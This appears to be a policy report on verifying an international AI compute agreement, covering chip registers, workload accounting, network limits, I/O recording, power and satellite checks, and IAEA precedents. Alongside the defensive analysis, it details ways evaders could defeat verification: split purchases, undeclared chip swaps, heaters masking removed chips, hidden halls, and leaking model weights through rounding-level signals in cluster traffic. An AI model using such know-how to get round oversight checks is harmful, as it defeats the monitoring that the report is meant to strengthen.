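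Training over the internet has progressed further than training on gaming cards. Covenant-72B, the distributed run mentioned earlier, produced a model with 72.7 billion parameters that matched Meta's Llama 2 70B with substantially less training data. The machines spent 94.5 percent of the time computing instead of waiting for data. But at 14 bytes per parameter, a full copy of the model needs about 1,000 gigabytes, the combined memory of 32 RTX 5090s. The run is therefore evidence that well-equipped sites can cooperate over the internet, but it doesn't show that single home computers can.

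Some training methods are designed for weaker hardware. Rahman cites SWARM (2023), which keeps training going on unreliable, poorly connected machines by moving work away from those that fail. Newer methods let different types of chips work on the same training run. An evader could therefore add old, unregistered accelerators to a hidden stock of better ones, so even 4,000 H100-equivalents would be useful.

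### Which records would reveal the gathering

| Way of gathering | Sales records | Power use | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state buys cards in bulk | Good evidence if the maker is abroad | Good evidence if the cards are in a few large sites | Weak, because the state can silence them |
| A company reuses old accelerators | Weak for old sales, better for disposal | Weak, because the site already draws power | Good evidence, from technicians and recyclers |
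| Volunteers pool home computers | None | None | Good evidence, because organizers have to recruit |

An order for a million cards is hard to hide from the manufacturer, but a state can spread it among distributors and shops that have little reason to record the final customer. It could also buy from domestic makers. Nvidia says Chinese makers of workstation chips and cards have seen "unprecedented growth" since 2022, and foreign verifiers would have no invoices for those companies' sales. Power use is harder to disguise, since a million RTX 5090s running at full speed would draw about 575 megawatts, not counting cooling. To avoid attention, a state would have to divide the cards among many small sites, and it would lose still more performance to the slow links between them.

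A company with old accelerators has already paid for them and has a building to run them in. Eight V100s, which match one H100, draw about 2.4 kilowatts, but a cloud company can easily afford the electricity. The company is most exposed in its paperwork, because if it reports that it sent 10,000 chips for recycling, an investigator can ask the recycler how many arrived.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice any attempt to pool large numbers of home computers. They also point out that cryptocurrency miners have long pooled hardware this way, so an organizer could pay owners and tell them their cards were doing something harmless. But the organizer would have to advertise to strangers, and an investigator could sign up and examine the software.

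### Privacy, cost and rules for bulk sales

A register of home gaming cards would be several times larger than one of AI chips and would contain ordinary people's addresses. On the assumptions above, it would have about 150 million entries. If 1 percent were wrong because of a resale or a house move, officials would have to investigate 1.5 million discrepancies to guard against about 500 usable H100-equivalents. Location checks would be worse, because a government, and perhaps a rival one, would learn when and where a person's computer was on.

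Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that monitoring consumer hardware could infringe privacy, but think the risk from dangerous AI would outweigh the downsides in most cases. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to thousands of AI chips running for several months, partly so that verification doesn't intrude on smaller uses. That limit seems right for home gaming cards as long as so little of that hardware is usable, but it would be harder to defend if a few dozen cards became enough for a dangerous training run.

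The simplest alternative is to exempt individual cards but not large collections of them. If a limit of 16 H100-equivalents counted every kind of processor, an owner would have to register at about 53 cards, each equivalent to 0.3 H100s. This would cover some animation studios and former cryptocurrency mines, but hardly any homes. Rahman's proposed memory limit would not cover these collections, because it counts only high-bandwidth memory and deliberately exempts rendering farms, which use the ordinary graphics memory found in gaming cards.

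Sellers could enforce such a rule by reporting anyone who buys more than, say, 50 cards in a year. To collect a million cards unnoticed, an evader would need at least 20,000 buyers. Banks already look for customers who split up payments to stay below a reporting limit, and card makers could look for purchases split up in the same way. According to IAPS, a handful of American companies dominate this market. IAPS also estimates that better rules and enforcement could cut a stockpile to about a third of its size.

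Factories are another place to check chips. American rules already require chip manufacturers and packaging firms to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-center chip. They can rebut this with a specification from an approved designer, or by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A treaty could apply the same presumption to large gaming chips and lift it once a shop had sold the card to an ordinary customer. The test would depend on what the factory made rather than how a company advertised it.

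Chipmakers could also make gaming cards worse at AI. Nvidia has done this with some cards, and its software license forbids using gaming cards in data centers. A state would ignore the license, and the Chinese workshops show that buyers can undo some physical limits. IAPS advises continuing to distinguish data-center chips from other chips for now, because it knows of no technical definition that designers couldn't get around.

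None of these rules would recover accelerators that companies bought years ago. To include them, an agreement could remove the speed threshold and register every working chip that a maker ever sold for AI in data centers. It would take roughly 600,000 chips as fast as a V100 to match 80,000 H100s. They would be a small addition to a register of millions, and nearly all of them would belong to companies, universities and governments.

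## Checking what located chips compute

Suppose every covered chip is registered and at its declared site, including 10,000 H100s in a data center that runs a chatbot for paying customers. The operator then stops serving customers and starts a training run. At 40 percent utilization, the run would take less than three days to pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues. An inspector who checked serial numbers, seals and locations would find everything in order, because no chip has moved.

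Finding out what chips compute is harder than finding out where they are. Scher and Thiergart point out that training and serving a model consist of the same basic arithmetic. Letting inspectors read the code would expose some of the operator's most valuable secrets, so the main proposals try to avoid it. The operator could account for its chips' time, inspectors could slow the network until training becomes impractical, or a device could record the data entering and leaving the cluster.

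### Accounting for chip-hours

In *workload accounting*, the operator shows that declared jobs took up so much of the chips' time that too little is left for a violation. Scher and Thiergart credit the basic scheme to a 2023 paper by Shavit. It works as follows:

1. The operator logs every job and the chip-hours it used. For a training job, the log includes the data, the settings and *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved along the way.
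2. The operator gives the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint, or *hash*, of each record, so that later changes would show.
3. The verifier then picks records at random.
4. A separate cluster that both sides trust re-runs a short stretch of each chosen job, for example from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results.
5. The verifier subtracts the explained chip-hours from the total available.

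Re-running a small sample of the recorded work can be enough. As with random checks on chips, 3,000 clean results give 95 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of records are false. The verifier should choose records in proportion to their chip-hours. Otherwise, an evader could hide the whole violation in one large job among thousands of small ones.

The trusted cluster is the hardest part to provide. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever trust the same advanced chip and proposes three small clusters in a sealed area of the operator's data center. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. In each cluster, ordinary AI chips redo the job without receiving the declared answer, so they can't fake a match. A much simpler computer then compares their result with the declared answer.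 A verdict leaves the sealed area only if all three clusters agree.

Two honest runs of the same job can also differ slightly, because rounding depends on the order in which chips add numbers. Cankaya argues that a re-run can match exactly if the operator records the chip model, the software, the division of work among chips and the number of requests processed together. So far, he has demonstrated this with unoptimized software on a small model.

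Even a perfect match doesn't prove how many operations the original job took. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP in theory, while the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they recalculate some results to save memory. An operator who falsely claimed to do this could use a third of the job's declared computing for something else. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a given job could run as an open research problem.

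### Making the network too slow for training

Pods, or closely linked groups of chips, have to keep exchanging corrections when they train one model together. A pod serving users only has to receive questions and send back text. Scher and Thiergart estimate this difference for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on pods of 128 H100s.

> Training: 405 billion parameters × 2 bytes / 6.2 seconds per step ≈ 131 gigabytes per second
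>
> Serving: 40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits ≈ 85 kilobytes per second

Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving. Distributed training narrows the gap, but even if it made each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, training would still need 13 megabytes per second, about 150 times as much as serving. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest, as an illustration, limiting each pod to 1 megabit per second in each direction, which would make such training about 100 times slower. For the earlier example of a model with 160 billion parameters, each compressed exchange would take almost five hours instead of three minutes.

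An evader could instead give each pod a few layers of one large model. The pods would exchange less data, but Scher and Thiergart calculate that training would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's, even with a hundredfold improvement from compression and similar methods.

The limit also hampers permitted work. It could block services that produce video, and loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to check what these transfers contain, since an evader could use them to exchange training updates.

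A network limit does not prevent training inside a single pod. At 40 percent utilization, a pod of 128 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, and a cluster of 10,000 H100s has 78 such pods. A pod of 16 H100s would need five years, and 16 chips were enough to serve the Llama model in the tests that Scher and Thiergart used. Pods of 128 would suit an agreement with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because one pod would need more than 600 years to reach it.

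Developers also train models on data that other models generate. Generating this data needs no more bandwidth than serving users, so a network limit would not prevent it. If data generation came to use most of the compute in training, an evader could run most of that compute on declared pods.

### Recording what enters and leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a recording device on every link between a cluster and the outside world:

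1. The device overwrites any part of a data packet's address label that could contain a secret message, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
2. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends them to the verifier. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of the same signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. The operator stores the original data.
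4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes. The operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed cluster, which re-runs the jobs that supposedly produced them.

The device makes it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, though it doesn't detect the training itself. Using the model inside the building would also be risky, because its answers would not match a re-run of the declared model.

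An operator could still leak some data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if re-runs tolerate small rounding differences, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. By the same calculation, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 46 days. Requiring re-runs to match exactly would prevent most of this, but the operator of the larger cluster could still leak about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures. That is far too little to leak a model, but enough for a page of plain text about every two weeks.

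The method also fails if the operator has another way to send data out, such as a hidden radio transmitter, so inspectors need continuous physical control of the site. As an extra safeguard, Cankaya suggests filling a pod's memory with random data, which would erase any model hidden there. He estimates this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for the disks.

### Access, readiness and cost

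The table compares the methods with switching the chips off. The times in years are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024.

| Method | Access it needs | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload accounting | Job records, code and models, inside a sealed cluster | Logs in under a year, re-running in 1 to 5 years | Cankaya's target for a whole system is below 10 percent of the hardware's price, ideally below 1 percent |
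| Network limits | Cables and switches, but no code | Under 2 years | New network equipment and the loss of some services |
| Traffic recording | Every outside link, and guards against secret ones | A design without hardware tests | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration device |
| Shutdown | The power supply | Under a year | Everything the chips would have produced |

For 10,000 H100s, which cost about $310 million, Cankaya's target would allow $3 million to $31 million, though this is a goal rather than a supplier's quote. Cankaya and colleagues expect their device to work for clusters of more than 100,000 chips using parts already on the market, but nobody has tested it against a skilled attacker.

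Network limits are the best choice for an agreement that has to start soon, because they need little new technology and reveal few secrets. They would also make recording easier by reducing the amount of data sent. If each of 78 pods can send only 1 megabit per second, the whole cluster sends less than a terabyte a day, apart from the occasional fast transfers. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews, which need little preparation, to provide some assurance until the technical methods are ready.

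### How many hours can stay unexplained

A cluster of 10,000 H100s provides 87.6 million chip-hours a year. At 40 percent use, it can perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. The table shows how large a training run the unexplained chip-hours would allow.

| Share unexplained | Chip-hours a year | Chips running all year | Possible training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 8.8 million | 1,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
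| 1 percent | 880,000 | 100 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 0.1 percent | 88,000 | 10 | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP |

To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the verifier has to account for all but 0.8 percent of the hours. About 375 random checks that find no false record would be enough to show that the log is that accurate. The operator also has to account for crashed jobs, tests and idle time, which could easily exceed 0.8 percent of the hours. Under the proposals that set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, the accounts could be much rougher, because the whole cluster would need eight years to reach that limit.

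The task gets harder when one state controls many clusters and can combine their unexplained hours. If the state has 2 million registered H100s, the 80 chips needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP are 0.004 percent of the total, and the verifier needs about 75,000 clean checks. Because a treaty limits the size of a training run, the percentage of chip time that can go unexplained shrinks as a state's stock of chips grows.

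Power readings can't close a gap this small. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100s to calculate upper bounds on the work that an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. In the worst case, the bound was 116 percent of the declared capacity. It can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a number format that the chip processes faster. With re-running and the tightest restrictions on the operator, the bound fell to 5.9 percent. If that figure also held for H100s, a cluster of 10,000 could hide up to about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations a year, 18 times the draft treaty's limit. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) had more success at detecting whether training was running at all, but it tested only one chip and needed a trustworthy recording of that chip's permitted work.

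### Cheating in the open or hiding chips

If the verifier can't explain 1 percent of the hours on 2 million registered chips, the state can use the equivalent of 20,000 chips for a violation. These chips already have power, cooling and staff, so the state has no reason to build a secret site. Neither a search for hidden buildings nor a perfect register would reveal the violation. The tolerance worked out earlier for a five-year agreement was 1,300 H100-equivalents. To keep the state below that, the unexplained share would have to be less than 0.065 percent.

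A complete register matters more as checks on chip use improve. Suppose the same state has also kept 10,000 chips off the register. If 1 percent of registered chip-hours are unexplained, the state has the equivalent of 30,000 chips for a violation, and finding 5,000 of the hidden chips removes only a sixth of that. If the verifier cuts the unexplained share to 0.01 percent, the state has the equivalent of 10,200 chips, and finding the same 5,000 removes almost half.

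Better checks also give owners more reason to keep chips off the register. If a state planning a violation expected strict audits, it would withhold more chips before the agreement starts. Some owners who plan no violation might do the same to protect trade secrets. Checks that protect those secrets therefore also help make the register more complete.

An evader can also combine hidden and declared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)* describes a cheater that does forbidden research in small secret clusters, then uses the results in large training runs on monitored ones. Re-running the training would confirm that it took place as declared, but not that its methods were legal. The paper therefore proposes that inspectors review monitored training for new methods. An unexplained advance could also be a sign of a secret cluster.

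Tamper-proof controls attached to AI chips could make the chips' location less important. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a sealed enclosure and restricts what the chip may run. An owner who couldn't defeat the controls would gain nothing by moving the chip to a secret building. They estimated in 2024 that the technology would take two to five years. It would not help with old chips that nobody had found and retrofitted.

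### Switching chips off

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires owners to power off chips whose use can't be verified well enough with the available methods. Inspectors or approved devices must then keep confirming that the chips stay off. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking the site's power draw and any on-site generators, and perhaps using thermal cameras. It is much easier to confirm that a building is using no power than to find out what thousands of running chips are computing.

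Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown reliable even when all other monitoring leaves doubts, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. Shutdown works only if the verifier knows about the chips and the operator obeys. A state could switch the chips back on, but it would then be openly breaking the agreement.

Keeping 10,000 H100s idle wastes about $170,000 worth of hardware a day, assuming each chip costs $31,000 and lasts five years. For the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the figure would be about $340 million a day, not counting the value of the lost work. Hospitals, banks and other customers would lose services they may depend on, and any ordinary computing on the same power supply would stop too. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend keeping AI chips apart from other important computers, and treat shutdown as a measure for emergencies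 and transitions.

An agreement could limit the damage by requiring only the clusters that nobody can yet check to be switched off, and letting each restart once inspectors had installed network limits or recording devices. Military clusters might stay off longest, because their owners would be least willing to admit inspectors. But the more declared chips are off, the greater the advantage for anyone who secretly keeps a few thousand running.

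## Checking declared inventories against power and heat

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center must draw power and remove heat roughly in proportion to the chips it runs. A verifier can measure both without access to code and compare them with the owner's declared inventory. Scher and colleagues expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

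### From a chip list to an electricity bill

At a known site, the verifier starts with the declared chips and works out how much power they should draw:

> Expected power = chips × power per chip × server overhead × cooling overhead × load

Server overhead accounts for the rest of the computing equipment, such as memory, ordinary processors and network switches. Cooling overhead also includes lighting and losses in the power supply. Load is the site's average draw as a share of its maximum. It is usually well above the 40 percent utilization assumed for training runs, which measures useful arithmetic, because a chip that is waiting for data still uses a lot of power. For 10,000 H100s, the calculation looks like this:

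| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 700 watts each | 7 MW |
| With servers and network | × 1.99 | 13.9 MW |
| With cooling and losses | × 1.3 | 18 MW |
| At average load | × 0.8 | 14.5 MW |

The figure for server overhead comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a page on a data center in Memphis. In September 2024 the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents on 139 megawatts of *IT power*, the supply for servers and network equipment. That is 1.39 kilowatts per chip, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten use a round 1 kilowatt. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a whole site typically needs about 1.3 times its IT power. The 80 percent load is an assumption.

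A meter reading of 14.5 megawatts would match this declaration, but it would also match others, because cooling overhead varies between sites. Google's data centers averaged an overhead of 1.09 in 2025, while the average for sites of 30 megawatts or more is 1.44, according to an industry figure that Epoch AI cites. The same reading would fit about 12,000 H100s in a building as efficient as Google's and about 9,100 in an average one. Metering the servers separately from the cooling plant removes this uncertainty.

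### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

If the owner won't let anyone read the meters, analysts can estimate a site's capacity from satellite images. Epoch AI does this in four steps:

1. An analyst identifies the type of cooling equipment, counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans. This takes images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.
2. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove.
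3. The analyst multiplies this by the number of units and subtracts a share for heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is the IT power.
4. Multiplying the IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or by 1.4 for others, gives the peak power of the whole site.

Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Product specifications suggest that cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. In tests against other evidence, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit that evidence, so it may be less accurate at new sites.

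Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes larger errors. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside. One of these data centers can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

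The best public test is Colossus 2, also in Memphis, which Elon Musk's company xAI built. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* (2025) counted 119 chillers with about 200 megawatts of capacity and judged that they could support roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. A later stock-market filing reported about 110,000 of these chips, drawing about 210 megawatts. In January 2026 Musk announced that the site had reached a gigawatt. Epoch AI replied that it had cooling for only about 350 megawatts and would probably not reach a gigawatt until May, according to ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026). By June, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, three sources roughly agreed. The cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts and the gas turbines about 900, while the company's filing implied at least 830.

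These are good results, but xAI was publicizing the site, not hiding it. Estimates can differ considerably even at a well-documented site. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts.

### What thermal images add

A count of cooling units shows how much heat a site could remove, which may be far more than it produces. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that analysts can't tell from ordinary images how fast the fans are turning. Thermal cameras can at least help show which equipment is running.

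The British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. Each pixel of its images covers a square 3.5 meters across, so a cooling-tower fan 5.5 meters wide fills about two pixels. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that such images reveal which substations are under load and when a new data center starts work, using a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, as its example. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes separate heat signatures across the mine's rooftop chillers and transformers, but quotes SatVu for the claim that these signatures show load.

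SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns* notes that SatVu's camera can't see through walls. The camera records the heat of outer surfaces, so it is misleading for SatVu's technical chief to say, in The National's *Oil pipeline damage to be tracked by heat-sensing satellites* (2026), that the images have enough detail to see inside buildings. Thick cloud also blocks infrared light, although SatVu advertises monitoring "regardless of weather".

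SatVu gives no estimate of the error in converting heat into megawatts, and the conversion would be difficult. Wind and sunshine change surface temperatures, and a cooling tower removes much of its heat by evaporating water, so it can be running at high load without looking very hot. A satellite also measures heat only at the moment it passes overhead.

Thermal images are therefore most useful for yes-or-no questions. HotSat-2 recorded activity at a Cuban oil refinery two days before the authorities announced it, according to SlashGear. If a site's chips are supposed to be switched off, a warm chiller plant would be a good reason to send inspectors.

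### Ten times the computing from the same power

Even a verifier that knows a site's exact power can't calculate its computing power without knowing which chips are inside. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. All five buildings have the same power, but the later ones get newer chips.

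| Building | Opening | IT power | H100-equivalents added | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 1.6 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 | 0.7 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 0.26 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 0.20 |

The age of the chips affects power use per H100-equivalent much more than the size of the site does. In Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), 509,000 H100-equivalents run on 421 megawatts, or about 0.83 kilowatts each. The much smaller site in Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* runs 20,000 on 16 megawatts, or about 0.8 kilowatts each.

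If Google replaced the chips in the first building with those projected for the fifth, the building's computing power would rise tenfold without any change in its electricity use. An evader could make the same kind of swap and keep declaring the old chips. A power meter could not detect this, but purchase records or an inspector opening a few servers could.

Epoch AI calculates the computing figures for Omaha from power. It assumes that a new building contains the chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened, then divides the building's power by the power each chip needs. This assumption is reasonable for an honest company, but an evader may have installed different chips, so a verifier can't use the result to check a declaration.

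Small percentage errors also hide many chips at a site this large. Five percent of 237 megawatts is about 12 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents at the site's current average efficiency. If the hidden chips differed from that average, the same power could run anywhere from about 6,000 H100-equivalents at the first building's efficiency to about 60,000 at the fifth's. In 2028, 5 percent of the site's power would be about 20 megawatts, enough for 45,000 H100-equivalents at the projected average.

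Cooling equipment sets an even looser limit in Omaha. One building has seven cooling towers, and Epoch AI's model puts their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matches the water flow in a permit. This capacity is more than two and a half times the 79 megawatts of IT power listed for each building. Epoch AI does not explain the difference, but Google may have wanted spare towers or room for denser chips. The surplus could cool roughly 100,000 additional H100-equivalents at the site's current average power per H100-equivalent.

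### When a site draws too much or too little

Suppose the owner of the 10,000 H100s in the first example declares them correctly, but the meter reads 17 megawatts instead of 14.5. About 1,700 undeclared H100s would account for the difference, but so would any one of three innocent causes: a load of 94 percent instead of 80, a cooling overhead of 1.53 instead of 1.3, or ordinary servers drawing about 1.9 megawatts before cooling.

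Inspectors can rule out innocent explanations for extra power one at a time. Separate meters for the servers and the cooling plant would show whether the building is inefficient. The operator's job records would show whether the chips were busier than expected. Ordinary servers are harder to rule out at a site that mixes AI with other work, because inspectors have to open racks to see what is in them. An evader would probably choose such a site and attribute the extra power to ordinary servers.

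A reading of 12 megawatts would be 2.5 megawatts below what the declared chips should draw. The chips might be idle more often than expected, since a load of 66 percent would explain the gap, or some might still be in boxes. But about 1,700 chips might have left the building. They might also never have been there, if two companies, such as an owner and an operator, declared the same chips at different sites. Comparing serial numbers would reveal the duplicates, and power readings could help show which site has the chips.

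Low readings matter because the missing chips may be running somewhere else. An evader could hide their absence by installing electric heaters that draw as much power as the chips did. Running 2.5 megawatts of heaters would cost about $1.8 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while 1,700 H100s cost about $53 million. A normal power reading is therefore weak evidence that the chips are still there, unless inspectors also open some of the cabinets.

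### How false a declaration has to be

A verifier using only satellite images has to decide how large a mismatch should raise an alarm. If it flagged every site whose estimated power differed from its declared power by more than a factor of 1.4, it would flag about one honest site in five, according to Epoch AI's error estimate. With 500 honest sites, that would be about 100 false alarms. Raising the threshold to a factor of 2 would cut them to about four, if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. But a site with exactly twice its declared power would then go unflagged about half the time.

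Power and heat checks would still expose grossly false declarations. If an owner declared 10,000 H100s at a site with cooling for 200 megawatts, no plausible error could explain the difference. In a similar case at Colossus 1, xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs taken in April 2025 showed 35, according to FAS. The company began removing the extra turbines after complaints. The dispute was about air pollution and didn't establish how many chips the site had, but it shows that outsiders can detect when a company has more than twice as much visible equipment as it is allowed.

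Analysts can check declared inventories against power and heat for a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that its catalog covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by early December 2026, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten had reported 15 percent in July. Inspectors can use mismatches to decide which of these sites to visit first.

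### Meters, cabinets and floor plans

Inspectors inside a site can measure much more precisely, but they first have to find every source of power. xAI supplied Colossus 2 with power from gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, so the local utility's meter would not have measured their output. The site also has batteries, which can shift power from one hour to another but can't supply extra energy for a whole month.

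The closer the meters are to the chips, the fewer chips can be hidden. The table assumes each meter is accurate to 1 percent and measures only the power supplied to the servers.

| Where the meter sits | Power measured | One percent of it | H100-equivalents it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole Omaha site | 237 MW | 2.4 MW | 2,000 |
| One 5-megawatt hall | 5 MW | 50 kW | About 60 |
| One cabinet of 72 GB200 chips | 137 kW | 1.4 kW | Fewer than 2 |

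A GB200 chip with its share of the server draws about 1.9 kilowatts, so a cabinet meter could in principle reveal a single extra or missing chip, but the power also changes with the chips' workload. Inspectors could ask the operator to run every declared chip at full power for ten minutes, which would expose missing or broken ones. To look for extra chips, they could ask the operator to switch off the declared ones and measure how much power the building still used.

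An evader could switch off its hidden chips during either test, so the meters also have to run all year. Baker and colleagues propose comparing such readings with the operator's job records, but note that someone still has to identify or design suitable sensors.

Inspectors also need to know that they have metered every room. Permit applications often include blueprints, according to Epoch AI, and inspectors can compare these with the building. If the inside measurements don't add up to the outside ones, there may be a hidden room. They can also follow the power cables and cooling pipes, since a hall full of AI chips needs thick ones.

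A state can falsify blueprints but not satellite images that others took during construction. FAS suggests that images of a building's foundations may reveal how many rows of racks it will hold. This only works before the roof goes on, and it would miss a hall that the owner later converted from storage space.

The Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates shows how small a hidden hall could be relative to its site. Its owner announced 20 halls of 5 megawatts each and a footprint of 100,000 square meters. A twenty-first hall of the same size would add 5 percent to the site's power and could hold nearly 6,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Colossus 2. It would need only about 1,000 square meters, by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate for such clusters. Satellite analysts could not detect a difference this small, because it is far below their method's error. A meter on the whole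 site would record the extra power, but the owner could attribute it to a busier month.

An evader may be able to hide chips in a declared hall instead of a secret one. The 1,300 H100-equivalents that a strict five-year agreement could tolerate would fill about seven cabinets of GB200 chips today. At the efficiency projected for Omaha's fifth building, the same amount of compute would need about 260 kilowatts, roughly the power of two GB200 cabinets. The extra cabinets could stand among hundreds of identical ones, so inspectors could not identify them from a floor plan and would have to check the chips themselves.

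## What nuclear safeguards show about undeclared facilities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent more than fifty years checking that countries without nuclear weapons don't turn material from power stations and laboratories into bombs. These checks, called *safeguards*, began as accounting for the material that countries declared. The IAEA added a search for undeclared sites after this accounting missed an entire weapons program.

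### How inspectors account for uranium and plutonium

A bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside reactor fuel, or *enriched* uranium, in which the share of the isotope uranium-235 is far above the natural 0.7 percent. The rules for counting both come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. Each state divides its plants into *material balance areas*, records what enters and leaves each one, and regularly measures what is inside. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements and work out how much is missing:

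> Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Whether a difference matters depends on the *significant quantity*, which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during production. Inspectors also work to deadlines. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, these depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, assuming it has already built and tested the rest of the bomb.

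| Material | Significant quantity | Usual deadline for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | The same | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Measurement error limits what inspectors can detect from the accounts. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used fuel and its measurements are accurate to 1 percent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The loss of enough plutonium for one bomb would be too small to distinguish from that error. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, inspectors would need a standard error of about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03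 percent.

Balancing the accounts every month helps detect a sudden theft, because 1 percent of a month's output is only about 7 kilograms. It does little to detect someone removing one kilogram a month, or 12 a year. INFCIRC/153 therefore supplements the accounts with seals and cameras, and requires inspectors to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for.

### What correct accounts missed in Iraq

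Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and until 1991 its accounts of nuclear material were in order. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad about twice a year to check the fuel for its research reactors, which included enough highly enriched uranium from France and the Soviet Union for roughly one bomb. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, inspectors found all of it in place.

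After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council forced it to let inspectors go anywhere. The inspectors uncovered a large undeclared nuclear program that had run for years alongside the declared one.

| Place | What Iraq did there | Why routine inspections missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Al Qaim | Extracted uranium from phosphate ore | Safeguards didn't cover mining and ore processing |
| Tarmiya | Began enriching uranium with large electromagnets | Iraq had not declared the plant |
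| Ash Sharqat | Was building a second plant of the same kind | Iraq had not declared it |
| Al Atheer | Worked on the design of a bomb | The rules followed nuclear material, not weapons research |
| Tuwaitha | Tested enrichment equipment and separated a few grams of plutonium | Inspectors went only to the declared parts of the site |

The electromagnetic method dates from the American bomb program of the Second World War, and most specialists thought it obsolete. It uses a lot of electricity, but Iraq had supplied Tarmiya through a buried cable from a substation several kilometers away. Aircraft bombed the plant during the Gulf War, but the planners did not know what it was for. Inspectors identified the program with the help of intelligence from governments and an Iraqi defector. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying the magnets away from a military base while soldiers fired warning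 shots. That September they found documents in Baghdad describing the weapon design.

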